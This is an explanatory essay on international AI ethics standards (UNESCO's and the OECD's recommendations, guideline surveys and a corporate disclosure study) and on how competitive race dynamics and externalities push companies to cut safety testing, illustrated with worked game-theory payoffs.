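# Universal ethical standards for AI and the economic incentives that work against them

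## What a universal ethical standard for AI is, and why commercial pressure works against it

A universal ethical standard for AI is a statement of what AI developers and users must or must not do, meant to apply to all countries and companies. International organisations, governments, churches, professional bodies and AI companies have published hundreds of such statements, most of them since 2016. Their principles overlap a good deal: AI systems should be safe and fair, people should be able to find out how the systems work and what happens to their data, and someone should be held responsible for damage. The statements contain much less about who should pay to put these principles into practice.

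Suppose a company has finished training a new model. It can release the model this week, or it can spend two more months testing it while a rival releases. Under almost any published standard, the company ought to test. Testing takes staff and computing time, but the delay probably hurts the company more, because in those two months customers sign with the rival, build their software around its product and lose interest in switching. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at the AI company OpenAI, adds that the first company to market can secure hardware, data and research talent before they become scarce.

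### The forms a standard can take

How much weight a standard carries in that decision depends first on its form, because the form settles whom it binds.

| Form | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle ("AI should be fair") | Anyone | Nobody, until another text takes it up | Criticism |
| Soft law: an agreed text, such as a recommendation or declaration, that no court can enforce | Usually governments, through an international organisation | Governments, politically but not legally | Criticism, loss of standing |
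| Treaty | States | The states that ratify it; companies only through national law | Complaints from other states or a monitoring body |
| Statute | A legislature | Companies and people in its jurisdiction, often including foreign companies that sell there | Fines, bans, lawsuits |
| Technical standard: a specification against which an auditor can check an organisation | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Organisations that adopt it, or whose customers or regulators insist on it | Loss of a certificate or a contract |
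| Company policy | The company | Its staff, and the company itself until it changes the policy | Internal discipline, bad publicity, sometimes a claim for misleading the public |

Treaties and statutes are binding instruments that create legal duties for states or companies. Instruments that cover more countries tend to have less force. Nearly every government can sign a declaration because signing commits it to little, whereas a statute with fines applies only in the market it governs. Technical standards can get their force from customers. If a bank buys only from certified suppliers, the certificate matters to those suppliers whatever the law requires.

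The same demand also requires different things depending on the form it takes. Any company can endorse the principle that AI systems should be transparent. A statute may require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and an auditor working from a technical standard may ask for records of how the company tested the system. A company's own transparency policy may be only a web page that it can take down.

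### How far the existing texts agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made the best-known early count of the principles in AI ethics documents. They gathered 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016, and sorted the wording into eleven principles. No principle appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The other six are beneficence, or doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

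Four years later, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) more than doubled the sample. The team merged two public inventories of guidelines, removed duplicates and searched the web for more, collecting 200 documents from 37 countries in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. They divided the reading among themselves, and one person then reviewed the whole set to keep the coding consistent. They found 17 recurring principles. The most common were much the same as in the earlier count, with the addition of reliability and safety (78% of documents). Emphasis varies with the type of author. Governments most often call for transparency (89.5% of their documents), civil-society organisations for fairness (88.2%), and companies most often promise reliability (87.5%), which is probably also the quality their customers are most willing to pay for.

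Both samples lean heavily towards rich countries. In the 2019 count, the United States and the United Kingdom together account for more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country appears in its own right. The larger sample has one document from Africa, seven from Latin America and eleven from China. India accounts for 0.5%, despite its large AI workforce. Corrêa and colleagues attribute some of this imbalance to their method. They could read only five languages, and a search for "guidelines" misses norms in other forms, such as the data protection laws that 17 of the 55 African Union members already had. The argument over whose values count as universal starts from this imbalance. Both counts also predate the binding European texts of 2024.

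A more basic problem is that such counts measure shared vocabulary. Jobin and colleagues grouped equality, non-discrimination, accessibility, redress and the right to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness", so two documents can count as agreeing while requiring quite different things. The researchers themselves found that the texts diverge on how to interpret each principle, why it matters, whom and what it covers, and how to put it into practice.

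Companies interpret transparency, the most popular principle, in very different ways. The Chinese technology company Tencent, in a framework that Corrêa and colleagues quote, promises to explain the decisions of AI systems "when appropriate". The accounting firm PwC, in a guide from the same collection, wants people to be able to look at the underlying model, explore the training data and see the reasoning behind each decision. A company could meet Tencent's standard with a paragraph on its help page, but PwC's would require it to reveal what it may regard as its most valuable secrets. For large neural networks, nobody yet knows how to do everything PwC's standard requires.

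Definitions of fairness also differ. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, takes it to mean that AI provides social and economic opportunities for all, while New Zealand's AI Forum takes it to mean that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A hiring tool that treats every applicant evenly might meet the second definition but contribute nothing to the first. Most of the documents hold developers accountable, but some extend accountability to users and even to the algorithm, which would benefit developers by shifting some responsibility away from them.

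Principles can also conflict with each other. Jobin and colleagues note that removing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people control over their personal data. Fernandes, in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Ethics with Derrida*, reviewed the literature on AI ethics in business and found that lists of principles in that literature are often written as if such trade-offs didn't exist and a company could always have both full privacy and full security.

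The texts give little help with enforcement either. Of the 200 documents in the larger survey, 98% offer non-binding guidance, and only 2% contain practical tools for carrying out their recommendations. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five propose binding rules. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares a smaller set of prominent guidelines, only four of which mention certification for AI products. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, a study of a safety scorecard for Australian workplaces, notes that adopting such guidelines is mostly optional and cites Hagendorff's verdict that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims".

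When ethical principles are loosely worded and weakly enforced, a company can gain goodwill by endorsing them, then apply whichever reading costs least or ignore them altogether. This is usually called ethics washing, which means using ethical language or bodies to look responsible without changing conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) summarises the research on it as a contrast between ethics as a reputational asset and ethics as a binding constraint, with the real decisions following product roadmaps and release cycles. *Why 'AI Ethics' Is a Misnomer* (Walther, 2026) observes that the phrase "AI ethics" now appears in boardrooms, procurement checklists and investor presentations as a signal of seriousness. People in a company may mean what they publish and still find it expensive to follow when the release date arrives. Ethics suppression, in which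 an ethical review still formally exists but has lost its practical influence, often begins that way.

### Externalities and the race dynamic

Part of the expense comes from externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so do not enter the company's accounts. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Someone who buys a car with bad brakes has a reason to complain and shop elsewhere, but a pedestrian hit by that car was never a customer. AI products also often affect people who did not buy them. When a court buys software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, a biased estimate harms the defendant, who has no say in the purchase. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are spread so thinly over so many people that no single company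 could easily be made to pay for them.

For very large harms, the gap between private and social cost becomes extreme. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use for the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. This calculation is persuasive only to someone who accepts that AI poses a risk of that order, as Jones reports many experts do. But no company would reach a comparable number by counting only its own losses, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

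Competition adds a second pressure, the race dynamic. In a race dynamic, each competitor gains by cutting safeguards whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all kept them. For example, two companies sell similar models, and each can keep or drop a costly safeguard, such as the two months of testing. The figures are units of profit.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
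|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps it** | Company 8, rival 8 | Company 2, rival 12 |
| **Company drops it** | Company 12, rival 2 | Company 5, rival 5 |

If the rival keeps the safeguard, the company earns 12 by dropping its own and 8 by keeping it. If the rival drops it, the company earns 5 by dropping and 2 by keeping. Dropping therefore earns more in either case, by 4 or by 3, and the same is true for the rival. Both drop, and each earns 5 instead of the 8 it would have earned if both had kept the safeguard. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is greedy or careless. Promising each other to keep the safeguard doesn't change the outcome, because a company that believes its rival's promise expects to gain 4 by dropping, rather than 3.

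A penalty can change the result if the expected penalty, which is the sanction multiplied by the probability of being caught and sanctioned, is large enough. Once it exceeds 4, dropping the safeguard earns less than 8 against a rival that keeps it and less than 1 against a rival that drops it, so keeping it is best in both cases. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a sanction of 20 units gives an expected penalty of only 2, and both companies still drop the safeguard. Raising the chance to one in four increases the expected penalty to 5, so both companies keep the safeguard even though the sanction is the same. If the expected penalty is slightly too low, at 3.5 for example, each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival. One keeps the safeguard and earns 2, while the other drops it and earns 8.5 after the expected penalty.

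This assumes that the rule reaches both companies. If the expected penalty is 5 but the rival operates where nobody enforces it, the rival drops its safeguard. The regulated company still keeps its own, because it would have zero left after the penalty if it didn't, but it earns only 2 while the rival earns 12, and the public gets the unsafe product anyway. The regulated company would also gain 3 units by moving out of the rule's reach. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate with ease, so national rules may lead countries to compete to attract them.

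Externalities and races usually occur together, but they call for different politics. In the example, both companies would welcome a rule that bound them equally, because it would raise each one's payoff from 5 to 8. If each company instead got 9 when both dropped the standard, and only outsiders were harmed, neither would have a reason to want the rule, and somebody else would have to impose it. How to interpret an AI company's call for regulation depends partly on which of these two situations the company is in.

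Industries have sometimes policed themselves, with mixed success. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on behalf of their owners. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme more highly, probably in part because it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose real sanctions. Nuclear companies therefore faced an expected penalty for breaking their promises.

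### Models and tests of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first well-known model of this kind for AI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

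When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ* / (*e* × *n*), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity *e* between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero. Surprisingly, with *e* back at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, because weak teams now know that they need to take risks and leading teams can see a close rival behind them.

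That result complicates the most popular principle in the surveys. A company may intensify a race by disclosing how far ahead it is, but may ease it by disclosing what safeguards it keeps. Askell and colleagues rely on disclosure about safeguards. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that the other side will cooperate, a higher payoff when both do, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that cheats, and a worse outcome when both cheat. In the example above, confidence alone has no effect. But if some change in the market raised the reward for mutual restraint from 8 to 13, any company more than 75% sure that its rival would keep the safeguard would do better to keep it too, and evidence of the rival's conduct would become valuable.

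*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies the same logic to the number of firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they would lose, on average, from reaching AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the model, firms also have a self-interested reason to ask for common rules, which would free them from having to match their rivals. Tan's *The Suicide Region* finds a similar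 puzzle among states. Under standard investment theory, extreme uncertainty is a reason to wait, yet the United States and China are accelerating.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the prisoner's dilemma model and invites readers to enter their own probability of catastrophe. The payoffs do depend on that probability. If it were so dangerous for both companies to drop the standard that each got only 1 instead of 5, a company facing a reckless rival would do better to hold back and take its 2. But as Dziuda points out, the company that holds back suffers the catastrophe too, so its 2 shrinks as well. The disagreement is about how much one company's restraint lowers the total danger when the others carry on.

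Evidence on how people behave in such a race is recent and thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play companies, and 340 participants finished. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader won 100 points but risked losing everything. That risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

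Players chose Unsafe often, even at 90%. The two researchers' preregistered predictions failed: behaviour at 60% and at 90% did not differ measurably, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe choices. The rival's last move stood out in analyses devised afterwards, and in the simpler models the odds of an Unsafe choice more than doubled after the rival had made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain because it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The players were also not executives, and their risks fell only on themselves, so the experiment has no externality. It supports the idea that one competitor's recklessness encourages another's, but it cannot show how large the effect is in a real industry.

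So far, AI models make poor substitutes for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and found no common strategy. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race, which is a reason for caution about any simulation that uses such play to forecast what companies will do.

### When good conduct pays, and what delay costs

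The pressure could plausibly be weaker than these models suggest. If dropping the safeguard would lose a company more than 4 units in sales, keeping it is the profitable choice even without a fine. Askell and colleagues, who generally worry about races, argue that buyers will pay less for a dangerous product if they know how safe it is, and that a scandal damages the maker's reputation and may bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation on the whole industry. Drug companies also profit from speed, but they don't keep cutting safety to compete with each other. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make these companies bear much of the cost of failure.

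Repeated competition also gives companies a reason to keep their safeguards, because a company that drops its safeguard today can expect its rival to follow. If each company keeps its safeguard until the other drops it, and then abandons its own permanently, the first to drop in the example earns 12 once and 5 in every later round. If both keep their safeguards, each earns 8 every round. Keeping the safeguard is therefore at least as profitable when each company believes the chance of another round is at least four in seven, or about 57%. This calculation fails if the companies cannot observe each other's safeguards, or if one of them believes the next release will decide the contest permanently.

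Being first may also be worth less than companies suppose. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and it works under clearer rules. Some studies of other industries find that these advantages often outweigh those of the pioneer. Companies also have motives besides profit, because their staff care what the products do. Askell and colleagues caution that treating companies as if they cared only about money can help make that true.

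The case is good where buyers can judge the product and are the ones at risk from it. It is weaker for AI than for most products because customers cannot inspect a large neural network for hidden faults, and developers often cannot predict how a system will fail. Where the harm falls on other people, even a fully informed customer may not care.

Delaying a useful model also harms people. If a model would help doctors catch a disease early and save 100 lives a month, holding it back for two months of tests would mean 200 deaths it could have prevented. The tests are still worth doing if they have, say, a 5% chance of revealing a fault that would have killed 10,000 people, since they then save 500 lives on average. At a 1% chance they save only 100 and are not worth the delay. Such figures are seldom available in real cases, and the company, which has an interest in the answer, usually has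 the best estimates. The published standards do not settle whether to test or release. Jobin and colleagues found 60 documents concerned with avoiding harm and 41 with doing good, and a conflict between those that would avoid harm at all costs and those that would weigh risks against benefits. A company with a useful product that has a small chance of a serious fault can therefore find support in the standards for either choice.

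## UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021 and what companies did with it

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more definite than most published standards about testing before release. It says that if an AI system could endanger human rights, its makers should test it broadly, in real-world conditions if necessary, before they put it on the market. UNESCO adopted the text in November 2021 and published it the following year. All 193 countries that were then members accepted it, more than had backed any earlier text on AI ethics. However, it is soft law, which member states apply "on a voluntary basis".

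### How governments agreed on the text

UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology produced a preliminary study in 2019, and that November the member states asked the director-general for a draft. She appointed a group of 24 experts in 2020. UNESCO invited public comments on their first draft that summer, and the experts revised it. Government representatives negotiated the wording in the spring and early summer of 2021. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, adopted the text on 23 November. Some passages read like compromises from those negotiations. Under the Recommendation, for example, governments should take account of local customs and religious traditions when they make AI policy, with "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights".

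The United States had no vote on the Recommendation because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. The US government has the most direct power over many of the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because they are American. Member states must submit UNESCO recommendations to their own authorities and report periodically on what they have done about them. UNESCO cannot punish a member that does nothing, and it cannot require even a report from a country that has left.

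### What it asks of governments and companies

The Recommendation consists of four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Five of the principles are familiar from the surveys of ethics documents, namely safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and responsibility. The others are sustainability, human oversight, public understanding of AI, governance that involves the people affected, and proportionality. Proportionality is probably the most demanding, because it applies before anyone builds or buys a system. Under this principle, anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, fits the context and is based on sound science. The policy areas are impact assessment, governance, data, international development,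 the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and health.

A few clauses of the Recommendation are firm. It states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly. The Recommendation also states that, as a rule, people should not leave life and death decisions to AI systems, and that governments should not give these systems legal personality, so that a person or an organisation always remains responsible for what the systems do. But UNESCO does not define social scoring or mass surveillance. Some governments that adopted the text already ran large surveillance programmes, and without a definition each could decide that its own programme was not mass surveillance.

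The text is mainly for governments, but it also has guidance for companies, some of it expensive to follow. Besides testing risky systems, companies should set up procedures to find and prevent harm to human rights, monitor their systems from design to retirement, and reduce their environmental impact. When an AI-based decision affects someone's rights, that person should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a member of staff who can correct the decision. Suppose a bank rejects 100,000 loan applications a year by algorithm, 2% of those applicants object, and each objection takes two hours to review. The reviews would take 4,000 hours a year, which is work for two to three full-time employees, and a bank of that size can easily afford them. Testing could cost a developer far more, because it delays sales.

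The policy area on the economy mostly covers workers and markets. Governments should help people whose jobs AI threatens, through retraining, social protection and, if necessary, new taxes, and should give these programmes enough public money. They should also keep markets competitive and stop dominant companies from abusing their position. UNESCO does not discuss whether competition itself could weaken safeguards, as it does in the race models. A new rival might lower prices but also lead every company to shorten its tests. The text also does not settle who should bear the cost of a delayed release.

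One clause does bear on the race, stating that companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries that have none. This would prevent a developer from taking less care with the products it sells abroad than with those it sells at home. But like the regulated company in the earlier example, an exporter that complied would compete against rivals with no such obligation.

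### Two tools for putting it into practice

UNESCO promised member states two tools, one for assessing countries and one for assessing individual AI systems. The tool for countries, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is a long questionnaire. A government arranges the assessment with UNESCO, and a national team collects answers about the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Some answers are statistics, such as the share of the population that is online. Others are descriptions, such as whether the country has a data protection law and who enforces it. The team discusses the findings with officials, companies, universities and civil society, then writes a report recommending what the government should do. Countries can repeat the assessment, since UNESCO treats readiness as changing over time.

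More than 70 countries are carrying out the Recommendation with the help of these tools, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). That figure counts finished and unfinished work together, so the number that have completed a readiness assessment is probably lower. The effects are easiest to see in national strategies. Nigeria explicitly used the Recommendation as a model for the AI strategy it published in September 2025. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also see its influence in the AI strategies of Kenya and Ghana and in Mauritius's plan for digital transformation. These are plans rather than laws, and UNESCO is assessing its own influence, but they come from Africa, which barely appears in the surveys of ethics documents.

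The Ethical Impact Assessment is for a single AI system. A city might, for example, want to buy software that selects welfare claims for fraud checks. The assessment would go roughly as follows:

1. Officials describe the system and its purpose, and ask whether they need AI at all or whether a simpler method would do.
2. They work out whom the system could affect, in this case claimants and caseworkers, and plan how to consult them.
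3. They go through UNESCO's principles one at a time, recording which safeguards exist and what could still go wrong. Under fairness, they would check whether the software flags immigrants more often than other claimants with similar records.
4. For each possible harm, they judge how likely and how serious it is, and decide who has to reduce it.
5. They publish the assessment where appropriate and keep monitoring the system after its launch.

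UNESCO designed this tool mainly for public bodies that buy AI, so customers could give it some force, as they do with technical standards. The Recommendation also calls on governments to regulate such assessments, particularly for public authorities, and to involve outside reviewers.

### What nearly 3,000 companies disclose

Companies seldom report doing anything similar. *Responsible AI in practice*, published in March 2026, contains the first results of the AI Company Data Initiative, a survey of how companies govern AI that UNESCO runs with the Thomson Reuters Foundation. It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, from banks to energy producers.

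The researchers favoured large companies and gave more weight to sectors in which AI could affect many workers. They aimed to draw about 60% of the sample from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. A language model searched each company's annual reports, policies and web pages for answers to the survey questions, and recorded an answer only where it found explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample by hand. Companies could correct the results or add to them, but only 14 actively shared their practices in the first year.

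| What the company reports | Share of all 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| At least one kind of impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| A data protection impact assessment | 18% |
| Adherence to a named AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An environmental impact assessment | 11% |
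| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| An ethical impact assessment | 5% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

Companies report strategies and committees much more often than the work that should follow from them. Among those with an AI strategy, 76% show no evidence of a policy for checking the quality of their training data. Nine per cent of all companies report controls against bias, and only 2% of that group, about five companies, mention an outside audit. The ethical impact assessment, which the Recommendation proposes by name, is the least common type of impact assessment in the table. Data protection assessments are the most common, probably because privacy law often requires them.

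Press accounts have put the share of companies that follow a governance framework at 10% instead of 13%, probably because the study describes the 87% without one as "nearly 9 in 10". The study also gives the share with a framework as 28.7% in one place. This must be a mistake, because most sectors are below 15% and even the leading one, communication services, reaches only 34.4%. The same 28.7% appears a few pages later as the share of companies assessing AI's impact that also have a policy on human oversight.

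Of the companies that name a framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, a binding law, although nearly half of the group operates outside the EU. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology follows with 12%, and the standards of ISO and its partner organisation with 10%. The researchers also looked for UNESCO's Recommendation but published no figure for it. It ranks below the ISO standards, so at most about 39 of the 2,972 companies, or 1.3%, can have cited it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to follow a framework with legal force. That is plausible, though a company that cites the AI Act may only be acknowledging a law it must obey to sell in Europe.

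All of these figures measure disclosure rather than conduct. The study found that 72% of companies report no impact assessment for AI, but some of them may carry out assessments and keep them private. In *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, Fowler, the foundation's director of responsible business, writes that these companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", which the study did not show. She also presents the figures for data protection and privacy assessments as shares of the companies that do some assessment, when they are shares of the whole sample.

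A survey of this kind can also err in the opposite direction by rewarding ethics washing. If one bank tested its credit model thoroughly but kept the results confidential on its lawyers' advice, and another published an excellent policy that its product team had never read, the second bank would score better. The survey also cannot show whether an assessment ever delayed or stopped a release, or how many people a company's systems have harmed, and one year of data cannot show a trend.

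When a company doesn't report a practice, that is still some evidence that it doesn't have one, because companies like to publicise what makes them look responsible. Almost 98% of the companies in the sample mention no way for employees to complain about AI, and most of these probably have nothing designed for the purpose. Businesses as a whole may also be doing worse than the table suggests, because the sample favours large companies, which report more. Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 16.4% report independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6% of those worth less than $2 billion.

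### Whether investors can make disclosure pay

The initiative depends on investors to turn disclosure into an incentive. Ten investors that together manage $1.2 trillion support it, and each can nominate up to 100 companies for the dataset. An investor can compare a company with its competitors, then use a checklist to ask who is responsible for AI, whether the company assesses its impact and what happens to the data it shares with AI suppliers. If the answers are poor, the investor can press for changes, vote against management, pay less for the shares or demand more interest on a loan.

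The last of these could matter. If lenders charged a company with $10 billion of debt an extra tenth of a percentage point, its interest bill would eventually rise by $10 million a year, and any safeguard that avoided the increase for less than that would pay for itself. But this works only if enough lenders charge the higher rate, because otherwise the company can borrow from others at the old one.

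The best evidence so far comes from ESG-AM, a Swiss asset manager that invests mainly in bonds. In the initiative's first year, it asked four companies to complete the survey. One, a telecommunications company, did so after a call with the investor and the survey team. A semiconductor company said that it lacked the resources but might take part later. A large technology company replied that it already disclosed a good deal and was giving priority to upcoming regulation, and a consumer electronics company never answered. ESG-AM does not report that any of them changed how it builds or uses AI. It expects disclosures to become more detailed as companies take part repeatedly, because it has seen this happen in a similar survey about workforces, but more detailed disclosures would not in themselves improve companies' conduct.

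Shareholder votes have put more visible pressure on companies. Fifteen proposals about AI at American companies in the 2024 and 2025 voting seasons won about 30% support on average, nearly double the average for other environmental and social proposals. That is still well short of a majority, and boards can usually ignore such proposals even when they pass.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO defend the approach on the grounds that "sunlight is the best disinfectant", but they give no example of a company that changed its use of AI because an investor had seen the data. One of their case studies does describe a change, but it doesn't mention investors. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, promised not to generate images of Indigenous peoples with AI, following guidance from its Indigenous Advisory Council, which was concerned that such images could spread stereotypes.

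The study also cites research by Thomson Reuters in which organisations with a visible AI strategy were twice as likely to see revenue growth from AI as those with a more informal approach. This is weak evidence that ethics pays, because the strategies may be purely commercial, and companies already doing well with AI may be more likely to write one.

Even attentive investors have a limited interest in preventing harm. They lose money when a company pays a fine, loses a lawsuit or drives customers away, but the share price may not move if the harm falls on strangers who cannot trace it to the company. Large pension funds are a partial exception because they own shares in most of the market, so damage that one company does to the rest of the economy reduces the value of their other holdings. Eva Cairns of the British pension provider Scottish Widows argues in a foreword to the study that pension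 funds should encourage better corporate behaviour to support long-term economic stability.

But investors also press companies to move fast. In a 2025 survey by PwC, 42% of investors wanted more transparency about companies' AI investments, and the same share wanted clearer information on returns and cost savings. Delaying a product for two months of tests may disappoint an investor's fund managers even if it pleases the ethics team.

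### The Riyadh forum and the case for national law

UNESCO's remedy for slow progress is more help for governments. In September 2026 it held its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Riyadh, co-hosted by Saudi Arabia. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, as saying that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). A closed ministerial meeting on 15 September ended with a joint statement by UNESCO, Saudi Arabia and ICAIRE, a Saudi centre for research on AI ethics.

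allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026) summarises what they agreed. Governments should continue to build on the Recommendation, and UNESCO should do more to help them write national strategies that suit their circumstances, cultures and languages. Developing countries, particularly in Africa, need a larger part in these discussions and better access to AI infrastructure. The statement also contains a call for cooperation with the private sector, but allAfrica mentions no new duty for companies and no deadline for anyone. Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi data and AI authority and co-chaired the meeting with Regnér, told the forum that countries should share principles but fit their policies to national priorities, as Xinhua reported. That makes agreement easier, and it also leaves each government free to decide how much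 to ask of companies.

Critics object that a text like this is unenforceable, and the disclosure study partly supports them. More than four years after the Recommendation's adoption, hardly any company cited it, and only one in twenty reported the kind of assessment it proposes.

Defenders can reply that UNESCO has no power to bind companies and that the Recommendation works through national law. Under it, governments should pass any necessary legislation, clarify who is liable for harm, and create "strong enforcement mechanisms". If they did, companies would follow many of UNESCO's ideas without mentioning UNESCO, so a count of citations would miss the effect.

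This reply correctly describes how international recommendations work, but it makes their success hard to test. Countries that legislate on AI borrow from many texts, and some would have passed much the same laws without the Recommendation. Its influence is also clearest in countries with little direct control over frontier developers. Even if Kenya or Ghana adopted every clause, a developer in California would still be subject to American law and pressure from American and Chinese rivals when deciding how long to test its next model.

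Such countries have more influence as customers. A ministry that buys software for schools, hospitals or tax offices can require the supplier to complete an Ethical Impact Assessment before it signs the contract. A supplier that refuses loses the sale, whatever the law in its home country. It might still give up one small contract, so the requirement would work better if several governments adopted it.

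## The OECD principles and the ISO certificate: standards designed to fit trade

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy market economies, hopes that buyers of every kind, not only governments, will come to prefer AI they can trust. One aim of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". If that happened, companies could earn back in sales what they spent on safeguards. Two more practical schemes depend on much the same hope: public reports that AI companies file with the OECD, and a certificate under the technical standard ISO/IEC 42001.

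### Five principles written with growth in mind

The OECD adopted its Recommendation in May 2019, two and a half years before UNESCO adopted its own. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times to help prepare it. All 36 OECD members at the time signed, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the European Union, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. China and India are not OECD members, but both belong to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation in June 2019.

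The Recommendation is soft law. The OECD regards it as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to carry it out. It has five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
2. **Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** Developers and operators should respect these throughout a system's life, and people should be able to oversee it.
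3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge the result.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should not pose unreasonable risks, either in normal use or under foreseeable misuse.
5. **Accountability.** Developers and operators should keep records of their data and decisions, and manage risks at every stage.

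In five further recommendations, the OECD asks governments to invest in research, support access to data and computing, keep regulation flexible and compatible across borders, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. The request for compatible rules is the clearest example of how the text fits trade, because a company that sells in 40 countries saves money if all of them define an AI system in the same way and accept the same documents.

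The OECD treats growth and rights as mutually supporting. In the preamble, it calls for policy that protects people and also "preserves economic incentives to innovate", but the text has no rule for cases in which those incentives favour the less careful company. Many of its duties have qualifications, such as "where feasible and useful" or "appropriate to the context". Unlike UNESCO, the OECD does not rule out any use of AI, even mass surveillance. A company could skip two months of testing if it judged that the remaining risk was not "unreasonable".

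The OECD has revised the principles twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In May 2024 it added provisions on misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and asked for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves dangerously. Neither revision gave the principles more legal force.

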